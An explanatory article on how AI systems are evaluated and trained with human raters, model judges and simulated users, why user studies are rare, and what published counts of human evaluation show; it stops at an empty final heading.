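# Human-in-the-loop and model-in-the-loop evaluation and training of AI systems, and why user studies are rare

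## People and models as judges, trainers and users

Developers of an AI system need a way to tell whether its output is good. When a task has one right answer, as in arithmetic, a program can compare the output with an answer key. Most of what people ask of a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from very large collections of writing) has no such key, because a report, for example, can have many acceptable summaries. Researchers therefore get judgements from people or, increasingly, from another language model. A process is human-in-the-loop when people supply the judgements, corrections or behaviour that decide its result, and model-in-the-loop when an AI model supplies them instead.

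Such judgements are used both to measure a system as it stands (evaluation) and to change it (training). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use evaluation to decide whether and how to release a model, researchers use it to choose what to improve next, and officials draw on it for policy. People were helping to train models before today's chatbots existed. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle in which developers pick out examples that a model cannot recognise, people label them, and the model learns from the new labels. The aim is an accurate model at the lowest cost.

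For chatbots, the usual label is a preference. Someone reads two answers and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these picks, and its scores guide the chatbot's further training. The field calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does the picking. A developer can use the same preference as a measurement or as a training signal. The distinction matters because a system trained on one kind of judge's preferences will tend to score well with that judge afterwards.

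### Three roles around one discharge letter

An invented example is a chatbot that explains hospital discharge letters to patients. A 74-year-old man goes home after treatment for heart failure. In his discharge letter, the hospital tells his family doctor, in abbreviations, that it has raised his daily dose of furosemide (a drug that drains excess fluid) from 40 to 80 milligrams, that he must stop taking ibuprofen, and that he needs a blood test within a week. The chatbot rewrites the letter in plain sentences and answers his questions.

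A human rater reads the letter and the explanation side by side and scores the explanation for accuracy and clarity, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 5. She does not have heart failure and will not be taking the tablets, so she can tell the developer only whether the explanation meets the standard in her instructions.

People also have to decide what should count as good, either by deliberating together or by giving expert criticism. Suppose a pharmacist wants the chatbot to keep strictly to the contents of the letter, a ward nurse wants it to add which symptoms should send the patient back to hospital, and a former patient objects that the words "heart failure" frightened her when nobody explained them. If the three of them exchange reasons, revise their views and agree on a rule, they have deliberated. An expert critic does related work alone. For example, a cardiologist might mark up a draft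 and note that one sentence makes the blood test sound optional.

The patient is the user. He may read an accurate and clear explanation, seem to understand it, and still take a single 40-milligram tablet the next morning because the old box in his cupboard is labelled "one a day". A score for the text would not reveal this mistake, which comes from the conflict between the explanation and the old label. Only a user study, in which people use a system for a task and researchers measure their behaviour, results or attitudes, can show whether the patient then takes the right dose.

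| Role of the person | Question the role answers | Model stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Is the explanation good? | Model judge: a language model that scores or compares outputs |
| Deliberator or expert critic | What should count as a good explanation? | AI feedback under written principles |
| User | Does the patient then do the right thing? | Simulated user: a language model that plays the patient |

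These roles leave out some of the people a system affects. Ziems and colleagues distinguish data workers, who label examples and rank outputs, from end users and from indirect stakeholders, whom a system affects even though they never use it. The man's daughter, who fills his pill box on Sundays, would be an indirect stakeholder. They also note that annotators and actual users can judge a system differently.

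In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) divide the same contrast more finely, using three distinctions. A measurement can cover the final output or the whole process of use, take the view of a third party or of the user, and assess quality or preference, meaning attitudes such as enjoyment and satisfaction. Of the eight possible combinations, they argue, ordinary evaluation covers one, in which a third party (or an automatic metric) assesses the quality of the output. For the discharge chatbot, the other combinations would include how many questions the patient needed before he understood his dose, whether he found the exchange tiring, and whether he would use it again. Quality and preference can also differ, since a patient may find an explanation correct and still dislike its bluntness.

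### What the stand-ins replace

A model judge does roughly what the rater does, using the same materials. The parallel is looser in the middle row of the table, where a developer writes down principles ("begin with what the patient must do today") and a model uses these principles to criticise drafts or choose between them. The model applies a standard that somebody has already chosen, so the pharmacist, the nurse and the former patient had their argument beforehand, if they had it at all.

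A simulated user is a model that is given a description of a person, such as a 74-year-old man who lives alone, has poor eyesight and keeps old tablets in the cupboard, and types questions to the chatbot as that person might. This can reveal that a chatbot loses track of the conversation by the third question, but it can't show whether a real patient would take the right tablet, because the simulated patient only produces text.

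Some recent work uses a model judge and a simulated user side by side. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer on behalf of different kinds of people. A language model plays the person and rates its satisfaction against the full need that the designers wrote for it, while a separate model judge rates the outcome from outside the conversation. Two human annotators, also outside the conversation, scored 990 outputs from 1 to 5 after seeing the dialogue and the final answer but not the original task. The simulated user's rating separated successful from failed outputs better than the external judge's did. This may be because the simulated user had been given the full need, rather than because it judged better.

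Researchers also have to check simulated users and model judges in different ways. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a study of assistants that ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous, nine people from a university read logged conversations. To test the simulated user, each of them played the person who had asked the ambiguous question, using a note of what that person had in mind, and said whether they would have ended the conversation at that point. To test the model judge, they rated whether the final answers were correct. Even the first check falls short of a user study, because the annotators got their "need" from a note and had no personal stake in the answer.

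### Two other meanings of the loop terms

Both terms have older or related uses that can mislead. In "model-in-the-loop" data collection, people write questions while a model answers them live, and the researchers keep the questions the model gets wrong. This produces harder test or training examples. Dynabench, a 2021 platform that Ziems and colleagues count among the alternatives to fixed tests, works this way. The model does not act as a judge in this process, because people still write the questions and decide the right answers.

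"Human-in-the-loop" also often means that a person approves or corrects an AI system's decisions while it is in operation. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, give the example of fraud detection, where software flags suspicious transactions and people confirm them. They reserve the term for systems in which the AI drives the decision, and propose "AI-in-the-loop" for those in which a person does, such as a physician who selects and adapts a treatment plan from candidates that software has generated. They argue that many systems called human-in-the-loop are actually AI-in-the-loop, and that accuracy alone is the wrong measure for these because the person's decision is what matters. A nurse who reads every explanation before it reaches the patient would be a human in the loop in this operational sense, acting as a safeguard. Her approvals help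 evaluate the system only if someone records and counts them, and her corrections help train it only if they go back into the model.

### Levels of testing an explanation

While the discharge chatbot explains a letter, the large neighbouring field of explainable AI tries to make AI models' own decisions understandable to people, for instance by marking the parts of a scan that led a model to its diagnosis. Researchers in that field faced early on the question of who must take part in a test. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted the possible tests into three levels, a scheme that also works well for other kinds of explanation.

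At the most demanding level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, real users do the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose, doctors use it to diagnose, and the experimenter counts errors found or new facts learned. The task can be shortened when experts have little time. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask experimenters to compare the results with how much explanations by other people help with the same task. For the chatbot, an experimenter would send some patients home with its explanation and others home after a talk with a nurse, then count how many in each group took the correct dose and had the blood test.

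Human-grounded tests use real people but simplify the task. Lay volunteers replace the experts, which makes the pool larger and the study cheaper. The volunteers may choose the better of two explanations. Given an input and an explanation, they may also predict the model's output or say what change to the input would change the output. Volunteers on the internet could read the invented letter with the chatbot's explanation and answer "How many 40-milligram tablets would you take tomorrow?" Their answers are evidence about comprehension, but a developer can truthfully report such a test as a "human evaluation" even if no patient has ever used the system.

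Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. They use a formal property as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, such as how few factors a model uses or, for the discharge letter, a readability formula based on word and sentence length. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests appropriate when a method is immature, when experiments on people would be unethical, and above all when earlier human experiments have shown that the property tracks what people can understand. Without those earlier experiments, the researcher does not know whether a better score means a clearer explanation. A test with simulated users arguably belongs at this level too, however lifelike the conversation, because its value depends on an earlier comparison with real people.

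*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), defines human-in-the-loop evaluation, within explainable AI, as any technique that measures how well explanations help people achieve their end goals. The usual proxy in that field is soundness (or faithfulness), the degree to which an explanation cites the true causes of a model's output. The book describes an experiment that compared soundness with usefulness. In two of its tasks, participants studied examples of a model's behaviour and then predicted its output on new images; in the third, they tried to learn from the model how to tell leaves apart. The experiment measured usefulness as participants' accuracy after studying examples with explanations, divided by the accuracy people reached without them, so a value above 1 means that the explanations helped. Soundness predicted this ratio poorly, and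 in two of the three tasks the sounder methods tended to be less useful. The result concerns explanations of image classifiers and may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that soundness must itself be tested as a proxy for usefulness.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability and validity are easily confused. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it captures what it is meant to capture. The readability formula is perfectly reliable because it always returns the same number for the same text. But it has little validity as a measure of whether the patient will take 80 milligrams, since an explanation in short, simple words can state the wrong dose.

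Researchers usually measure raters' reliability by their agreement, often using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. High agreement doesn't show that the ratings are valid. If every rater rewards a warm tone, they will all give a high score to a warm explanation that omits the blood test. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, studied the practice of having outsiders read logs of people's conversations with a recommendation system and score qualities such as the user's satisfaction, trust and rapport. They found a strong halo effect, in which many of the supposedly separate scores reflected one general impression of quality. The trust scores in such data may therefore hold little information about trust itself.

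Ecological validity is how closely a test setting resembles real use. Ziems and colleagues treat it as a central difficulty for static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a program can score without a user. They grant that controlled tests give cleaner signals, but say the results often fail to carry over to systems that people converse with.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

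Researchers distinguish trusting a system from relying on it, although people treat the two as the same in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance is acting on that party's advice. Each can occur without the other. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses "reliance without trust". The man with the discharge letter would be an example if he thought poorly of the chatbot but followed its advice because it was Sunday night and nobody on the ward was answering the telephone.

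Questionnaires only partly predict how people behave. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.425 between participants' stated reliance on an AI system and their actual tendency to follow its advice. Stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a researcher who had only the questionnaire would misjudge many participants.

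More reliance on AI advice is not always better, because the advice is typically imperfect. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines appropriate reliance as following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found no consensus on how to measure it. One difficulty is that the total number of correct actions doesn't show how well a person judges the advice. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 95 are right. A patient who follows all of them acts correctly 95 times, but he has used no judgement and has accepted all five errors. Another patient follows 90 of the 95 correct pieces, recognises four of the five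 wrong ones and acts correctly in their place. She acts correctly 94 times, one fewer, although she is far better at telling good advice from bad. Which record is better depends on how much harm the errors would have done, since a doubled dose of the wrong drug is worse than several needless calls to the pharmacy.

Agreement with the advice is also an imperfect measure, because a person may have made the same decision without it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 therefore used a sequential design, in which participants typically decide alone, then see the advice and decide again. The change between the two decisions shows the effect of the advice. To compute it, the experimenter needs to know which advice was correct and needs a person with a decision to make.

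## Literature counts: how often AI systems are tested with people

Measuring appropriate reliance requires human participants, and several research teams have counted how often AI papers include them. Their estimates range from under 1% of papers to about two thirds. Most of this variation comes from which papers each team included in its total and how it searched them for signs of human participants.

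### The 0.7% figure for explainable AI

The lowest count is for explainable AI. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications. Their first search looked for papers whose title or abstract had a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning", or used the abbreviation XAI. It found 18,254, excluding reviews and papers in languages other than English. A second search kept only the 253 papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user experiment" or "end-user feedback". Three people scored each of these. They set 16 aside as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 reported testing a method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, her employer,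 that the team had expected 30% or 40%.

The count of 128 is careful because people read those papers, but the percentage calculated from it is less reliable. The team read none of the 18,001 papers that the second search excluded, and the percentage treats them all as papers without a human evaluation. This would be safe only if the second search had caught nearly all the papers that report a test on people, which is very unlikely given its search terms. The search required "human" or "user" to be followed by experiment, test, trial, evaluation, validation, feedback or interview. It would miss an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 radiologists", although "user study" is the field's ordinary name for such work. It would also miss "we evaluated the explanations with users", because "users" comes after "evaluated". And some authors who give half a page to an experiment with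 volunteers never mention it in the abstract.

Because there are so many excluded papers, wrongly excluding even a small share of them would make the count far too low. If 5% of the 18,001 had tested their method on people, that would add 900 papers, seven times the 128.

*Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable-AI papers that contain user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and her colleagues found. This is direct evidence that their search missed many. The two teams assembled their collections separately, so dividing 607 by 18,254 gives only a rough share, but if all 607 papers belonged among the 18,254, the share would be at least 3.3%.

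Suh and colleagues anticipate some of this, arguing that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested anything on people, which is still very low. The arithmetic is right, but they have no evidence that the error is no larger than that, and an older count suggests that it is larger for some parts of the field. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. They got 606 hits, removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work, and read the main text of the rest. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method, one in five evaluated it with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing.

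One in five is almost thirty times 0.7%. The gap comes partly from reading whole papers instead of searching abstracts, and partly from which papers were counted. All 312 papers proposed a method that was supposed to explain something, so it was reasonable to expect a test with people. The 18,254 can include any paper that mentions explainable AI in its abstract, such as one in which a hospital team applies an existing technique to its own data. Suh and her colleagues accept that some work, such as research that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries, may not need a broad test with people, but they believe such papers are a small minority.

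The older figure stops in 2020, before chatbots were widely used, and its twelve conferences do not include the main ones on human-computer interaction, where user studies are probably more common. But it does describe the kind of paper that dominates the large machine learning conferences. Srinivas used a language model to survey explainability papers accepted at three of these conferences, and reports in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that most propose new methods and very few deal with applications or evaluation.

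One in five is therefore the better estimate for explanation methods at leading conferences up to 2020. Nobody has a good estimate for the whole field since then, although getting one would take little work. If somebody read a random sample of 300 of the excluded papers and found a human evaluation in a fifth of them, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points.

Suh and colleagues also found that 109 (46%) of the 237 papers whose abstracts used a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" had not tested their method on people. Some authors considered the method explainable by design. Others had only trained it on data from people or compared its output with labels that people had written earlier. This finding has attracted less attention than the 0.7%, but it is more reliable because it does not depend on the 18,001 unread papers.

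The 0.7% figure has been repeated without an explanation of how it was reached. The paper infers that fewer than eight of every 1,000 papers that do not mention humans test their explanations on people, although nobody on the team had read such papers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account presents this inference as a finding about "approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans at all". The librarian, Nora Smith, is more cautious in the same account, saying that whether a paper uses human evaluators "should be an easy question to answer, but it gets messy real fast".

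### Text generation: is human evaluation declining?

Human evaluation is far more common in research on text generation, which includes summarising, translating and holding a conversation. Three large counts published in 2026 draw on the ACL Anthology, the online archive of computational linguistics research. Their results conflict on whether human evaluation is declining.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG*, ran three language models over the full text of 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. The models identified whether each paper generated text and whether it used automatic metrics, a model judge or human evaluation. A further model checked the majority answer against the paper and corrected it if necessary. The team then kept the 3,334 papers on the 30 most common tasks with open-ended output. Fewer than 1% of these papers used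 a model judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. By 2025, the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%, below the share using model judges.

In the same year, 16% of the papers checked a model judge against human ratings. More than half of the papers had no model judge, and among those that had one, about a third made this check. Over the whole period, 679 papers used a model judge and 254 of them (37%) compared it with people. The team's abstract reports this result as "fewer than 8%", which is 254 divided by all 3,334 papers. Of the 179 papers that used both a judge and human raters but reported no comparison, 76% had measured at least one quality, such as coherence, with both, so the data for a comparison already existed.

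Yang and colleagues also asked whether model judges are replacing human evaluation. They fitted a regression that predicts whether a paper includes human evaluation from its year, task, conference and use of a model judge. With the other factors held constant, papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.41). The team concludes that growth in model judges does not mean substitution. A comparison between papers cannot establish this, because thorough researchers may use more evaluation methods of every kind. The regression could have given the same result even if some laboratories had used human raters in 2021 and only a model judge in 2025.

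In the same regression, papers from 2025 were 0.86 times as likely as those from 2020 to include human evaluation, although the interval only just excludes no change. Multiplying this ratio by the one for model judges puts a 2025 paper with a judge at 1.10 times the 2020 level and one without at 0.86, so the estimated decline is among papers that use no judge. This assumes that a judge had the same effect every year, which nobody has shown. Task matters more than either year or the use of a judge. Papers on translation and question answering were about half as likely as others to include human evaluation. Question answering is also the fastest-growing of the large tasks, so some of the fall from 51% to 43% reflects a change in what researchers work on.

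*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how the choice of denominator affects the result. It started with all 9,172 papers from the main conferences of 2023 to 2025 and used keywords, then a majority vote of three language models, to find those on long-form generation (free-form text, excluding translation and computer code). The same voting method identified which of these used human evaluation. The figures below are the paper's per-conference counts added up by year, with percentages calculated from the totals.

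| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 2,314 | 2,810 | 4,048 |
| Papers on long-form generation | 731 | 871 | 2,018 |
| Long-form papers with human evaluation | 446 | 573 | 872 |
| As a share of long-form papers | 61% | 66% | 43% |
| As a share of all papers | 19% | 20% | 22% |

At ACL, the second largest of these conferences in each of the three years, the share of long-form papers with human evaluation fell from 66% in 2023 (192 of 289) to 44% in 2025 (351 of 806). Yet the number of long-form papers with human evaluation almost doubled, and their share of all papers at the conference hardly changed. The change was in the middle row, where long-form generation grew from under a third of all papers to half within a year. Many of the additional papers used no human raters, and may come from areas where human rating was never customary. The table cannot show whether researchers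 who used to recruit raters have stopped.

The language models that sorted the papers also made mistakes. When the team read 356 of the papers that had passed both filters, 72 did not belong. If that error rate was similar each year, the trend still holds, but the levels may be too high. The team also checked for missed papers, a check that the 0.7% figure lacks. Of 50 long-form papers that the vote had rejected for lack of human evaluation, three did include it.

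Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, find no decline in human evaluation. They searched the text of 24,291 papers, dating back to the 1950s, for expressions such as "human evaluation", "Mechanical Turk" (a marketplace for small online jobs) and "inter-annotator". Since 2018, between 34% and 42% of papers each year have reported human evaluation, and a regression on 2015 to 2025 data shows no significant trend.

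The three results are compatible if we account for how much translation each collection includes. Machine translation makes up more than half of the 24,291 papers. It has well-developed automatic metrics, only about 28% of its papers use human evaluation, and very few use model judges. The overall rate of human evaluation in that collection would therefore stay fairly level even if dialogue researchers changed their habits considerably. Translation makes up about a quarter of the set in which human evaluation fell by 8 percentage points, and Mei and colleagues, who excluded translation, found a much steeper fall. Steeper declines in collections with less translation are what we would expect if the decline is confined to newer kinds of text generation, but the collections cover different periods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

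Differences in the venues covered may also hide a small decline in human evaluation. For recent years, Schmidtová and colleagues included only nine major conferences and journals, while their older material includes workshop papers, which report human evaluation less often. They acknowledge that this makes the recent rates look somewhat high by comparison.

The search method affects these counts as much as the denominator does. Schmidtová and her co-authors counted a paper only if it had the name of a language model next to a verb of evaluation, as in "GPT-4 evaluates". They found 224 such papers in 2025, roughly 12% to 15% of that year's papers, whereas the count that used language models to read each paper found 46%. A third search, in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), looked for judge-related words in titles and abstracts across the entire Anthology and returned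 650 papers. Reading full texts had found more, 679, among only 3,334 papers from four conferences. Abstracts evidently omit much about how authors evaluated their systems, which is another reason to doubt a figure based on abstracts alone. Searching abstracts also produces false hits. Of 49 papers on multilingual or less-resourced languages that the third search returned, 16 were about topics other than model judges, such as the moral judgements of language models.

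Schmidtová and colleagues report that 61% of papers with a model judge also include human evaluation, and the figures from Yang and colleagues give a similar 64% (433 of 679). By either count, over a third of papers with a model judge involve no people. The number of papers with human evaluation is still growing, but their share is shrinking in the newer kinds of text generation.

### Raters counted, users mostly uncounted

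All three text-generation counts mostly measure the use of human raters. Mei and her co-authors define human evaluation as having annotators examine and assess model outputs, and Yang's team defines it as evaluation that people produce by following a guideline. A paper in which three students score 170 summaries for fluency counts fully. For the discharge chatbot, these counts would measure how often someone grades the explanation, but not how often anyone checks whether the patient takes the right dose.

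In the papers that Mei and colleagues read themselves, people mostly gave yes-or-no judgements, chose between two outputs or marked a scale. An older method, post-editing, comes closer to actual use. A person corrects the system's output until it is acceptable, and the amount of correction gives some indication of how useful the output was for the work. In the count by Schmidtová and colleagues, post-editing appeared in 28.6% of papers with human evaluation at its peak around 2014 and 2015, but in only 6.1% in 2025. Rating scales rose from 13.8% to 28.7% over the past decade. So even where the overall share of human evaluation has held steady, the methods have moved further from actual use. Schmidtová and colleagues also cite work by Ehud Reiter, a researcher on text generation, as evidence that the field pays almost no attention to its systems' real-world effects.

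Counts of studies in which people actually use a language model are hard to find. The nearest equivalent comes from robotics. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of research on robots and large language models, lists 58 papers with laboratory experiments, 17 with field deployments, 29 with interviews, 70 with questionnaires and 52 with technical evaluations. The categories overlap, since one paper can combine an experiment with a questionnaire. Tests with people are evidently normal in this field, though laboratory experiments outnumber field deployments by more than three to one. But human-robot interaction researchers study interaction by definition, so their practice is weak evidence of how developers test chatbots or writing assistants. There seems to be no comparable count for those systems, which many more people use.

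Because of this gap, the evidence does not give a percentage for user studies of language models. It does support saying that most papers proposing explanation methods do not include user studies, and that human evaluation of generated text usually means having people rate it. Why researchers avoid user studies is a separate question, and the reasons include cost and the difficulty of recruiting the right people.

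### How researchers report the human studies they run

These counts do not distinguish careful experiments from quick polls of colleagues. Of the 128 explainable AI papers that had tested their method on people, 13 did not report the number of participants and three gave only an approximate number. Suh and colleagues found many papers that recruited college students although the intended users were pilots, doctors or security analysts. Others relied on two or three experts. Some researchers only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and one with grammatical errors or faulty logic, a baseline so weak that it can make almost any method look good.

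The larger collection has similar faults. Most of the user studies that Pičulin and colleagues analysed were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and used participants and conditions that differed considerably from real ones. Most also lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no information about how the model reached its decision. Without a placebo, an experimenter can't tell whether participants benefited from the content of an explanation or were merely reassured to see one. The search that yields 0.7% probably misses many user studies, but many of those would be weak evidence that a method helps anyone.

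For text generation, Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 details that a reader would need to repeat or interpret a human evaluation. They gave credit for any information on an item, however little. The median paper reported 7 of the 20. Nearly all named the qualities that raters judged, but only about half included the instructions raters received. The number of raters was missing from 23% of papers and the number of rated outputs from 15%. Fewer than half reported how much raters agreed. Among papers that described their raters, 13% used their own authors, who know what result they are hoping for.

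None of the 284 papers reported a power analysis, a calculation, made before a study, of how many ratings it needs to detect a difference of a given size. Among papers that gave the number of rated outputs, the median was 170. If raters compared two systems on 170 outputs and preferred the new one 55% of the time, the margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points, assuming independent judgements, so the result would be compatible with no preference. Readers can seldom learn this from the paper, because only 9% of papers reported any statistical measure of uncertainty.

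These percentages are approximate. On yes-or-no items, the contributors who did part of the coding agreed with the lead authors 81% of the time, with a moderate Cohen's kappa of 0.51. The broad picture would hold even with considerable error. Poor reporting also matters for model judges, because researchers validate them against human ratings like these, and the team saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used people to validate a judge. Of the papers, 29% mentioned payment and 11% mentioned a decision by an ethics board, so the published record is a poor guide to what human evaluation costs and how often it needs approval.

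## Costs, logistics and ethics: why user studies are rare

Researchers in AI safety and ethics broadly agree that evidence from people is valuable, yet many do not collect it. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 of these researchers and interviewed 17 about research with people, including interviews and fieldwork as well as experiments. Respondents said the main barriers were shortages of time, funding and access to participants. The sample came largely from one conference and respondents were unpaid, so it probably overrepresents people interested in the subject. The barriers are also self-reported, and may differ from the time, money and access a study actually requires.

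### One study from question to result

Suppose the developer of the discharge chatbot wants to know whether it helps people work out what to do, compared with the hospital's letter alone. The cheaper study recruits adult volunteers online and asks them to imagine that the letter is theirs. All of them read it, and half also use the chatbot. Everyone then answers three questions: how many 40-milligram tablets to take tomorrow, which medicine to stop, and when to have the blood test. A participant succeeds by getting all three right.

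The times below are assumptions for a small team with some experience, since papers rarely report staff hours.

| Step | What the team does | Staff time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and sample size | Fixes the comparison and the definition of success, calculates how many people it needs, tries the task on a few colleagues | 4 weeks | none |
| Ethics approval | Writes the application, the consent form and a plan for storing data | 1 week | 6 weeks |
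| Interface | Builds a website that assigns people at random, runs the chatbot and records every answer | 3 weeks | none |
| Recruitment and running | Screens and pays participants, answers their messages, repairs faults | 2 weeks | none |
| Analysis | Removes careless or automated answers, estimates the difference, writes up the result | 4 weeks | none |

The study takes 14 weeks of work and 20 weeks from start to finish. If a researcher costs $2,000 a week including overheads, staff time comes to $28,000. A team that already has a suitable website and an approved procedure could do it for much less, which is one reason user studies are easier for laboratories that run them regularly.

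Better software can shorten only some of these steps. *Mind the Gap* (2025) asked software engineering researchers about proposed features for tools that support user studies. Respondents favoured nearly all the features, but the proposals did not fully address problems including ethics review and recruitment.

### How many people the study needs

The number of participants depends mainly on the smallest difference the team wants to detect. Suppose 43% of people succeed with the letter alone. For a comparison of two equal groups, a standard approximation for the number of responses in each group is

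n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here p is the starting success rate and d is the difference. The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, meaning the team accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a difference of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 2 × 0.43 × 0.57 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 385 responses per group. For 5 points it gives about 1,540, because halving the difference quadruples the number of responses needed.

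The 385 responses per group have to be independent. Researchers can recruit fewer people by giving each person several tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) asked each participant to complete four shopping requests with an AI customer service agent. But four answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than answers from four different people. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, the study needs 385 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 616 responses per group, which takes 154 people instead of 385. Researchers can do this with volunteers, who can read four invented letters in one sitting, but usually not with real patients, who tend to have only one letter each.

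Some methodologists want stricter standards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the significance level for new causal claims at 0.5% instead of 5%, which would raise the 385 responses per group to about 650. For studies of dangerous capabilities, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, ask for at least 95% power, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That would require about 640 responses per group at the 5% significance level and about 970 at 0.5%.

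A small sample also makes a finding of "no difference" less informative. Seshadri and her colleagues compared young adults in several countries and found no statistically significant difference in how often the agent succeeded. With about 40 people per group and four tasks each, a comparison of two groups has 80% power only for differences of roughly 15 percentage points or more, even if all the responses are independent, so the study could easily have missed smaller differences between countries.

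### Whether pay is the obstacle

Seshadri and colleagues recruited eight groups of about 40 people and one of 22, or roughly 340 in total. The four tasks together were expected to take 35 to 40 minutes. They report paying everyone the same standard amount but do not give the rate. At an assumed $12 an hour, 340 people working for 37.5 minutes would earn about $2,600. A recruitment platform's fee might add a third.

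The discharge study would need 770 volunteers to detect a 10-point difference. At $12 an hour for 20 minutes each, they would be paid $3,080 in total, about a ninth of the assumed staff cost. Detecting a 5-point difference would take 3,080 volunteers and $12,320, still less than half the staff cost.

Hourly pay is similar in studies that use people only as raters. For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) paid an average of £9.95 an hour for ratings of short sentences. A rater can score a sentence in seconds, whereas each response in the shopping study took more than nine minutes. Still, a laboratory that can afford a full-time researcher can usually afford a few thousand dollars for volunteers, so pay is unlikely to stop a study that almost any adult can join. A simulated user saves the wages, but the larger saving is the weeks of approval and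 recruitment.

User studies cost more when the participants have to be experts. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, runs experiments in which experienced programmers do their own work with and without AI. In its second experiment, which covered more than 800 tasks, METR paid $50 an hour. Assuming the tasks took two hours each on average, pay alone would come to at least $80,000. At the $150 an hour METR paid in its first experiment, it would come to at least $240,000.

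Researchers often avoid this expense by recruiting non-experts. *SPHERE* (2025), a proposed standard for describing evaluations of human-AI systems, reviewed 13 language-technology papers with user evaluations and found that only three had recruited experts in the relevant field. The others used crowd workers (people paid to do small online jobs) or students, or did not describe their participants' background. The review is small, but it agrees with what Suh and her colleagues found in explainable AI.

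Money does not always solve the recruitment problem. In the shopping study, the team could find only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over, the group for which the agent succeeded least often. For the other countries, a lack of available participants limited the study to people under 35. The people who are hardest to recruit may be those for whom a system works worst, so a shortage of them can make the system look better than it is.

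Product teams describe similar problems. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on top of language models. Three said specialists were expensive to recruit, one said "humans don't scale", and another said colleagues found testing boring and slow. The study did not measure the teams' costs.

Yet 17 of the 19 collected some feedback from users, so contact with users is common in companies even though published user studies are rare. Much of this feedback comes from thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and several interviewees doubted how useful these are. A researcher on legal software explained that a single click cannot show which of many possible errors occurred. Some teams also watched people use the product and learned things the clicks hadn't shown. In one session, the engineers saw a bug, but the user was delighted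 because the system had done what he wanted.

The interviews also suggest that user studies are rare partly because their results can be hard to act on. Seventeen interviewees had difficulty turning evaluation results into improvements. When a young Black woman told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising, the team accepted her judgement but did not know whether to change the instructions, the length of the answers or the order of the conversation. A manager who expects a user study to find problems that nobody knows how to fix may see even a cheap one as a poor investment.

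### How models outrun studies

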